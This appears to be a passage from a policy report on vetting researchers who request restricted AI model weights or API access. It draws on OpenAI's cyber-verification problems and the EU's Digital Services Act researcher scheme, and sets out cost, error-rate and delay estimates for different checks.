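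On 19 August, users began reporting lost access in the OpenAI forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*. One had completed verification on 11 August, and another had lost access a day after receiving a welcome email. Several said the verification page had returned to its starting point without warning. Someone who evidently worked for OpenAI replied that "a technical issue" had affected a limited number of users, and told them to look for an email explaining how to verify again.

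For some of them, the new verification failed. *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) was started by a user who had used the programme for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that the technical issue had ended the user's access and recommended reapplying. When the user reapplied, they got a message that their identity couldn't be verified or their account was ineligible. Support then said it couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result. In the longer thread, another user described being rejected three times, after which the page no longer let them start.

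OpenAI said on its help page that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected individual accounts. It apologised and called this its own error. It said it would judge new applications under its current requirements and that reapplying didn't guarantee approval.

This explanation has two possible readings. The fault may have cancelled valid approvals, in which case OpenAI made honest users prove themselves again and wrongly rejected some of them. Or the fault may have approved people who didn't meet the requirements, and OpenAI removed their access when it found out. The help page fits the second reading slightly better, because OpenAI says there it corrected the fault and removed the access. OpenAI hasn't published the number of accounts affected or said which reading is right.

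The complaints don't show how many legitimate researchers lost access or whether users in poorer countries suffered more. Forum posters are self-selected, and nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what they used the models for. The complaints do show what happens to an individual when a verification system gives an answer without explaining it. OpenAI says on the same help page that the programme doesn't support retries or appeals.

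Users were left to guess why they had been refused. In an earlier thread, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a user said they failed verification after renewing a lapsed paid subscription, and claimed that OpenAI automatically refuses new accounts. If true, this might explain what happened to the user in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, who had been in the programme since April. Their work email didn't qualify for OpenAI's stronger account security, so support suggested using a personal address, and OpenAI then refused the new account. OpenAI hasn't publicly confirmed such a rule, and the user had no way to find out whether it exists.

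Wrongly excluded researchers may also turn to models with fewer controls. Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (July 2026) reported that some cybersecurity researchers were leaving American models for open-source ones, some of them Chinese.

A gatekeeper for weights can't undo a mistaken approval once the weights are downloaded, so it has more reason to be strict beforehand. It will refuse more honest people as a result, and therefore needs a better way to hear from them.

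### What the remedies cost in security

Hostile requesters will look for the easiest route. Suppose 20 of them apply and each has a 2 per cent chance of passing the standard checks. The chance that at least one gets through is about 33 per cent. If the gatekeeper adds an alternative route for people without the usual credentials, and an impostor has a 10 per cent chance of passing it, all 20 will probably choose that route, and the chance that at least one gets through rises to about 88 per cent. An alternative route should therefore accept different evidence for the same claims and be about as hard for an impostor to pass as the standard checks.

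A human reviewer could accept the substitutes in the table. The last column shows how each could fail.

| What the requester lacks | Possible substitute | How an impostor could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| An institutional email address | A call to the department, using a number from a national register | An accomplice answers for the department |
| Indexed publications | Code or unpublished work, which the requester explains in a live call | A hidden expert supplies the answers |
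| A document the software can read | Inspection of the original by a notary or university office | Someone bribes the official |
| A colleague the gatekeeper knows | Statements from two regional vouchers | The vouchers collude |
| An employer | A sponsor that keeps the weights on its own computers | The sponsor lends its name without supervising anyone |

Most of these are harder to fake than a reply from a university mailbox, so human review doesn't have to weaken security, but it does if the reviewer accepts a good story as proof. Carter and Butchello would let a "reasonable explanation" replace other proof of affiliation, but a language model can write one in seconds. For any model above low risk, the reviewer should check the facts in the explanation before accepting it.

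#### Sponsorship of outsiders

Universities have little reason to risk sponsoring an outsider, but a nonprofit that already supports independent researchers might be more willing. However, a small organisation could start selling sponsorships, or a state could set one up to sponsor its own applicants.

The gatekeeper can reduce both risks by giving the sponsor the only copy, on a managed cluster where the researcher can run experiments but can't export the files. This could be safer than giving a professor a personal copy. It would also suit the researcher between jobs, whose old university could let her keep her account as a visitor until October. But the sponsor has to pay for the computers, and few small nonprofits could afford hardware for the largest models.

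#### Regional vouchers

In regions where a gatekeeper knows few people, it could appoint trusted researchers to vouch for applicants. It might find these researchers through the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African machine-learning researchers, and check them as carefully as anyone else who can vouch. If 20 researchers could each vouch for three applicants a year, and each applicant needed two vouches, the scheme could admit up to 30 people a year.

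Every person added to vouch for researchers is someone an attacker could bribe or impersonate. In a small research community, two of these people may also depend on the same professor for their jobs, so their statements wouldn't be independent. The gatekeeper should choose people from different institutions, and preferably different countries. It shouldn't set a lower standard for the Global South, because an attacker anywhere could claim to work there.

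#### API access instead of weights

API access is the least risky of these remedies because the host keeps the weights. Carter and Butchello argue that it is also fairer, because many people who could download a model lack the computing power or expertise to run it. They therefore distinguish "openness" from accessibility. Some of their interviewees cited Galaxy Hub, which gives biologists access to data-analysis tools, as an example of how a hosted service can reach more users.

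A researcher in Kampala with a slow connection and no large computers might prefer a good API to a file of several hundred gigabytes. But an ordinary API doesn't expose a model's internals, so sending every unfamiliar applicant to one would leave research on those internals to people at established universities. The host should also offer remote white-box access to those who need it, with the extra vetting that requires.

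Researchers who rely on an API also depend on the host's decisions. The Daybreak users lost their tools overnight, while anyone with downloaded weights could have continued working. A host could reduce this problem by letting researchers save their results and, unless it has evidence of misuse, by giving notice before it closes an account.

#### Reasons for refusal

Explaining a refusal helps honest applicants, but it can also show a fraudster what to correct. The gatekeeper can safely explain a mismatch between two things the applicant supplied. Telling Chenchaohsun that the names on the document and the account were in different scripts would have revealed nothing new. The gatekeeper should still follow NIST's advice not to reveal which detail failed to match an official record.

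In cases between these, it can say which claim it couldn't confirm and list the evidence it would accept. If it writes "We could not confirm that you currently work at this institute," an honest applicant can ask the director to call. A fraudster learns only that the affiliation check failed, and still has to find someone who will confirm the affiliation.

#### Appeals

An appeal gives an impostor another chance. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, three independent attempts would raise the total to almost 6 per cent. But a second attempt is harder for someone inventing the answers if the reviewer can see the first application, because the reviewer may notice that the supervisor's name or the date of a degree has changed.

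Allowing one appeal, decided by someone who didn't make the first decision, would correct many mistakes at modest risk. The applicant should have to supply new evidence or point to a specific error, and the weights should stay locked until the reviewer decides. If a step failed for a technical reason, such as a blurred photograph or a fault in the gatekeeper's software, the applicant should be able to repeat it without using up the appeal, and a person should be able to unlock the page.

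## Cost, error and delay with thousands of requests

Call-backs, interviews and appeals make vetting fairer, but they take staff time. A gatekeeper with thousands of requests has to decide which checks to pay for, how many mistakes to accept and how long honest researchers can reasonably be asked to wait.

### The checks side by side

In the table, M means a published price or a recorded waiting time, and E means an estimate from assumed staff time and rates. The last three columns are judgements.

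| Check | Cost per applicant, and who pays | Time to decision | Stops | Misses | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutional email | $2 (E), gatekeeper | Hours to days for AlphaFold 3 (M) | Curious people with no university account | Ghost students, account thieves, graduates with working mailboxes | Researchers with no institutional address |
| University login | $2 (E), gatekeeper | Seconds (E) | Impostors without an account, most former staff | Thieves using a current account | Staff of universities outside a federation |
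| Signing official | $250 (E), university; $50 to $410 (E), gatekeeper | Two to six months at one university (M) | Impostors who claim a post they don't hold | Insiders, front institutions with their own official | Independent researchers |
| Publications and ORCID | $6 to $12 (E), gatekeeper | Minutes to a day (E) | Impostors with no record | Buyers of authorship, patient groups | Doctoral students, industrial scientists |
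| Document and face check | $3, or $16 with an interview (E), gatekeeper | Minutes to days (E) | Invented people, thieves acting without the owner's help | Rented identities, insiders, state-issued passports | People with expired papers or documents the software misreads |
| Two vouches | $27 to $127 (E), mostly the vouchers | Days to weeks (E) | Strangers nobody has worked with | Patient infiltrators, colluding vouchers | Researchers without contacts |
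| Search for hidden ties | $12.40 (E), gatekeeper | Within 30 working days for 98% of UK applications (M) | Scientists whose other employer appears in public records | Cover names nobody has recorded | People wrongly flagged for past work in listed countries |
| FBI-style records check | About $140 (E), payer undecided | Not published | People with a disqualifying record | Anyone with a clean record | Foreigners outside the country |
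| Security clearance | $735 Secret, $6,240 Top Secret (M), government | 197 and 243 days (M) | People with serious debts, crimes or foreign ties on file | Insiders who act from conviction or change later | Nearly all non-citizens |

The clearance is the only check with a measured price per applicant, and there are no measurements of how often any of the checks misses a hostile requester. The table is therefore better for comparing the checks than for setting a budget.

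A university login, a publication check, a document check and a search for hidden ties would together cost about $23 per applicant, or $117,000 for 5,000 people. Sponsorship would cost about $1.5 million if each university sent ten requesters. The gatekeeper would pay only $250,000 of that, so it would underestimate the total cost if it looked only at its own budget.

### 5,000 requests, 50 of them hostile

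Suppose 5,000 people request a model's weights and 50 of them are hostile. The gatekeeper runs two checks on everyone, an affiliation check and an identity check with a short interview. Assume the affiliation check misses 60 per cent of hostile requesters, the identity check and interview miss 30 per cent, and each check wrongly refuses 5 per cent of the honest people who reach it.

If the two checks fail independently, 30 hostile requesters pass the affiliation check and nine of those also pass the interview. The gatekeeper turns away about 248 of the 4,950 honest researchers at the affiliation check and another 235 at the interview, about 483 in total. It approves 4,476 people and refuses nearly twelve honest researchers for every hostile requester it stops.

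Vetting has reduced the hostile share from 1 per cent of applicants to 0.2 per cent of approved users, still twice the 0.1 per cent that the gatekeeper could tolerate in the earlier example of a very dangerous model. With nine hostile people holding the weights, a leak is very likely. To cut the chance of admitting any of the 50 hostile requesters to 10 per cent, the gatekeeper would need a third independent check that caught nearly 99 per cent of those who passed the first two.

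Vetting takes 45 minutes per applicant: five on the university's staff page, 25 on the identity check and interview, and 15 on the project. For 5,000 applicants, that is 3,750 hours, which costs $150,000 at $40 an hour, or $30 per applicant.

How long applicants wait depends mostly on when they apply. If 5,000 requests arrive evenly over a year, keeping up takes the equivalent of a little over two full-time reviewers. If they all arrive in the week of the release, five reviewers will need about 23 weeks, and the average applicant will wait more than 11. Meta received over 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA in about five months. Reviewing them at 45 minutes each would have taken 75,000 hours, or 44 years of one reviewer's time, and cost $3 million.

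### When the same people beat both checks

The figure of nine assumes that people who pass the affiliation check are just as likely as the others to pass the interview. In practice, people who can pass one check are often more likely than average to pass the other. In the worst case, the 15 people who can pass the interview are all among the 30 who pass the affiliation check, and the gatekeeper admits all 15.

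Differences in skill can produce most of this overlap. Suppose that of the 50 hostile requesters, 40 are lone impostors and ten work for a state. The state's people pass every check, while each impostor has a 50 per cent chance of passing the affiliation check and a 12.5 per cent chance of passing the interview. Across all 50, the affiliation check still misses 60 per cent and the interview 30 per cent. But the gatekeeper now admits 12 or 13 of them on average, including all ten from the state, who are probably the most dangerous.

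Checks can also fail together when they depend on the same evidence. A thief who controls a professor's mailbox can answer the confirmation email, and may be able to reset the passwords for the university login and the ORCID account. A gatekeeper that counted these as three separate checks would be relying on one mailbox. A face match, or a call to the department on an independently obtained number, could still fail, but not because the thief controls the mailbox.

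A gatekeeper can test whether its checks miss the same dishonest applicants by hiring testers to apply under false pretences. It should record which testers beat each check as well as how many did. Suppose six of ten testers beat the affiliation check and three beat the interview. If those three are among the six, the affiliation check caught no one the interview missed.

### Which assumptions matter most

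The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hostile admitted if failures are independent | Hostile admitted if the same people beat every check | Honest refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9 | 15 | 483 |
| 10 hostile requesters instead of 50 | 2 | 3 | 487 |
| Affiliation check misses 40%, not 60% | 6 | 15 | 483 |
| Interview misses 10%, not 30% | 3 | 5 | 483 |
| A third check, missing 50% and wrongly refusing 5% | 4 or 5 | 15 | 706 |
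| Each check wrongly refuses 2%, not 5% | 9 | 15 | 196 |
| Each check wrongly refuses 10%, not 5% | 9 | 15 | 940 |

Improving the interview helps even if the two checks' failures overlap completely, while improving the weaker affiliation check helps only if they don't. Adding a mediocre third check is the worst option in the table because it refuses another 223 honest researchers and may not stop any dishonest ones. A gatekeeper should usually spend any extra money on improving its best check.

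The rate of wrongful refusals affects honest researchers far more than the number of attackers does. If the same honest researchers fail both checks, the gatekeeper turns away about 248 of them instead of 483, but it repeatedly refuses the same group, such as staff of small institutes.

Appeals add little work by comparison. If all 483 honest applicants and 41 hostile ones who were refused appealed, and a reviewer spent an hour on each, the work would grow by 524 hours, or 14 per cent. Suppose the appeals admitted 80 per cent of the honest applicants and 5 per cent of the hostile ones. The gatekeeper would then admit 386 more researchers and two more attackers. That is worthwhile for a model of modest risk, but for a very dangerous one the reviewers would have to be much harder to fool.

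### Cheap checks first

When every applicant must pass two checks, the cheaper order depends on the price of each check and the share of applicants it refuses. Suppose check A costs a and refuses a share r of applicants, while check B costs b and refuses a share s. Running A first costs a + (1 − r) × b per applicant, and running B first costs b + (1 − s) × a. A should go first when a / r is less than b / s. Running a cheap check first saves nothing if it refuses nobody.

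In the example, only about 268 of the 5,000 applicants fail the affiliation check. Doing this check first saves reviewers 40 minutes on each of them, or about 180 hours in total, which is only 5 per cent of the work. Varying the amount of attention each applicant gets saves more.

The gatekeeper should start by asking applicants whether API access would be enough. If 3,000 honest applicants accept it, reviewers are left with 2,000 requests, which take 1,500 hours. The hostile requesters will presumably insist on the weights, so their share of the requests under review rises from 1 to 2.5 per cent. The remaining applicants therefore deserve more scrutiny on average, and the gatekeeper has more time to provide it.

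Software can then run the simple checks and pass unclear cases to a person. If it settles 70 per cent of the 2,000 requests, reviewers will need 450 hours for the other 600. But a careful attacker will prepare a request that looks clear-cut, so reviewers should also examine a random tenth of the 1,400 cases the software settled, which adds 105 hours. If nine of those 1,400 came from hostile requesters, the sample would have about a 61 per cent chance of including at least one of the nine, so finding none would be only mildly reassuring.

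Costly checks should come last and apply only to the riskiest weights. Carter and Butchello expect fewer biological tools at their two higher risk levels than at the lower ones, so most developers in that field would seldom need these checks.

Doing the checks one after another saves money but adds delay. If sponsorship took three months and a Top Secret clearance took eight, a researcher would wait eleven months. Starting both at once would cut the wait to eight months, but would mean spending money on clearances for researchers whose universities then refused to sponsor them.

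### The EU's vetted researchers

A gatekeeper need not do all this work itself. The European Union has given a similar job to public regulators. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online platforms, lets approved researchers obtain unpublished data, such as records of removed posts, from services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 28 such services, including ChatGPT, which the European Commission added in August as a search engine. Although the law was not written for model weights, the regulators face much the same question of which strangers to trust with restricted material.

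Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, lists seven criteria. Applicants must show that they:

- belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research
- are independent of commercial interests
- have disclosed their funding
- can keep the data secure and confidential
- need the data they ask for, for the period they ask for
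- will study risks to society in the EU and the measures against them
- will publish their results free of charge

The criteria cover need and security more fully than most programmes do, but none directly tests whether the applicant is a competent researcher. The evidence also varies in strength. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, suggests an employment contract as proof of affiliation, but for commercial independence it accepts a declaration, which a dishonest applicant could sign anyway.

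Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country, which gives a first opinion. The regulator in the country where the service has its EU base makes the decision, normally within 80 working days. If it approves, it tells the company what to provide and how, and it can require researchers to work in a secure environment from which they can't copy the data. *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, a summary by the law firm Matheson, adds that the regulator can end access if a researcher no longer meets the conditions.

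Demand for Article 40 data access has been much lower than researchers predicted. In Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them within six months. The scheme opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, nearly seven months later, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The survey spread through research networks, and Coimisiún na Meán called its demand figures only indicative.

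Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, quotes a Commission official who said in May that no researcher had yet obtained access. In September, Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, summarised a talk in which Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, said that regulators had still approved none. If this second-hand account is right, more than ten months of vetting had produced no approvals. The scheme received 49 applications in seven months, so it also can't show how a public regulator would cope with 5,000.

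Honest applicants can be refused. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes a request for TikTok data from three academics at two Dutch universities. They applied on the day the scheme opened, and two of them had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. After about 80 working days, the Irish regulator found they had failed five of the seven criteria.

The applicants worked full time at the universities but hadn't proved their affiliation, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority making the decision. They had applied through the Dutch regulator and assumed that Dutch administrative law would apply, but the decision fell under Irish law. The regulator also wanted more information on their commercial independence, data security, choice of data and publication plans.

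Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and think such sensitive data should have strict safeguards. They now see an application as the university's responsibility and think it needs lawyers and security staff from the start. They also warn that incomplete applications waste places in a long queue.

A gatekeeper could avoid some of that waste by checking within a few days that documents are complete and in a language its reviewers can read, and letting applicants correct them before the full review. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) drew a similar conclusion from its pilot of the scheme, in which researchers needed a way to update their applications.

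### Who should do the vetting

A developer knows its model's risks best, but it also has a stake in who studies the model. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, examined access programmes at six AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found that control over access lets developers favour research that matches their priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. The evidence comes from interviews and published policies, so it shows that developers can favour such research more clearly than it shows how often they do.

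The social network X is a stronger example. Under another part of Article 40, companies themselves vet researchers who want data that is already public. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers Only If They Last* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker to which researchers send their correspondence with platforms. X had given none of the applicants in the tracker direct access. It rejected some outright and repeatedly asked others for more information. Researchers who have had trouble may be more likely to contribute to the tracker, but in Coimisiún na Meán's survey, only two of 27 researchers who had used platforms' own programmes received all the data they had requested. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and in July 2026 it accepted X's promise to reform its vetting.

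A developer that wants many people to build on its AI model may also approve requests too easily, particularly if it expects others to bear most of the harm from a leak.

A model hub sees requests for many developers' models, so it could notice one person applying under several names. But it would need staff who can judge research, and it would have an incentive to keep developers happy and downloads high. A government can search police and intelligence files, but many foreign researchers would be ineligible or unwilling to apply.

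Harrington and Vermeulen recommend that policymakers create an access programme run by an independent mediator. EDMO's pilot found that an independent intermediary can speed up vetting considerably if the timetable is realistic. But independence alone doesn't ensure that researchers get access, since the EU's regulators have apparently approved no more people than X did. The mediator also needs money. If developers fund it directly, they can threaten to withdraw the money, and if applicants pay, poorer ones will drop out. For biological tools, Carter and Butchello want research funders to pay for shared platforms and to offer cheap computing to developers who manage access properly.

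It is probably best to divide the work between an independent body and the developer. The body would check who requesters are, where they work and whether they can do the research. The developer would set the model's risk level and could object to a project on narrow grounds, such as a security problem at the requester's laboratory. The body would decide disputes, so that a developer couldn't turn away a critic by claiming that the project didn't need the weights. Under the DSA, a platform can similarly ask the regulator to amend a request because it doesn't have the data, or because disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

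### One approval for many gatekeepers

The EU scheme has common criteria and a single website, but according to Coimisiún na Meán, a researcher must still apply separately for each platform and each new project, and anyone who joins the team later must also apply. The 103 researchers in its survey planned nearly six applications each, and would have had to prove their affiliation every time.

Sharing the checks on each person would save a lot of work. Suppose ten gatekeepers each receive requests from the same 5,000 people. Working separately at 45 minutes per request, they would spend 37,500 hours. If a shared body checked each person once, taking 30 minutes, and each gatekeeper spent 15 minutes reviewing each project, the total would fall to 15,000 hours. That saves 60 per cent of the time, or $900,000 at $40 an hour.

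However, a mistake does more damage when gatekeepers share one decision. With the error rates from the earlier example, ten gatekeepers deciding independently would each wrongly refuse about 483 honest researchers. The average researcher would lose access to one model in ten, and hardly anybody would lose all ten. If one body decided for everyone, about 483 honest researchers would lose access to all ten models.

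Ten independent gatekeepers give each hostile requester ten chances, so about 43 of the 50 would obtain at least one model. A shared decision would stop 41 of them from obtaining any model, but the other nine could download all ten. Each model would have about nine hostile users under either system. Real gatekeepers rely on similar evidence and would often make the same mistakes, so the difference between the systems would be smaller than these figures suggest.

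Sharing therefore improves security only if the shared check is better than the separate ones. Some of the time saved could be used to improve it. If the body spent two hours on each person instead of 30 minutes, the total would be 22,500 hours, still 15,000 fewer than under separate vetting.

Only some facts about a researcher are suitable for sharing. Identity rarely changes and competence changes slowly, but a researcher can lose a post within a month, and a good reason to study one model may not apply to another. A shared credential should therefore list what the body confirmed and when, for example that the researcher's face matched their passport on 3 March and a university confirmed their post on 5 March. The gatekeeper of a low-risk model might accept both facts, while the gatekeeper of a dangerous one could call the university again.

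A shared credential is also more valuable to steal, because a thief who takes over one account could try to download every model it covers. Gatekeepers can limit this by requiring a new face match before each download and by questioning anyone who requests several models in quick succession. They should also report downloads to the shared body so that, if a credential turns out to be false, the body can tell each gatekeeper which models the impostor downloaded.

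The body should be equally specific when it can't approve someone. If it reports only a refusal, ten gatekeepers may also refuse the person without checking further, much as they might with a shared exclusion list. If it reports that it confirmed the person's identity but not their current post, the gatekeeper of a low-risk model can still give them access.
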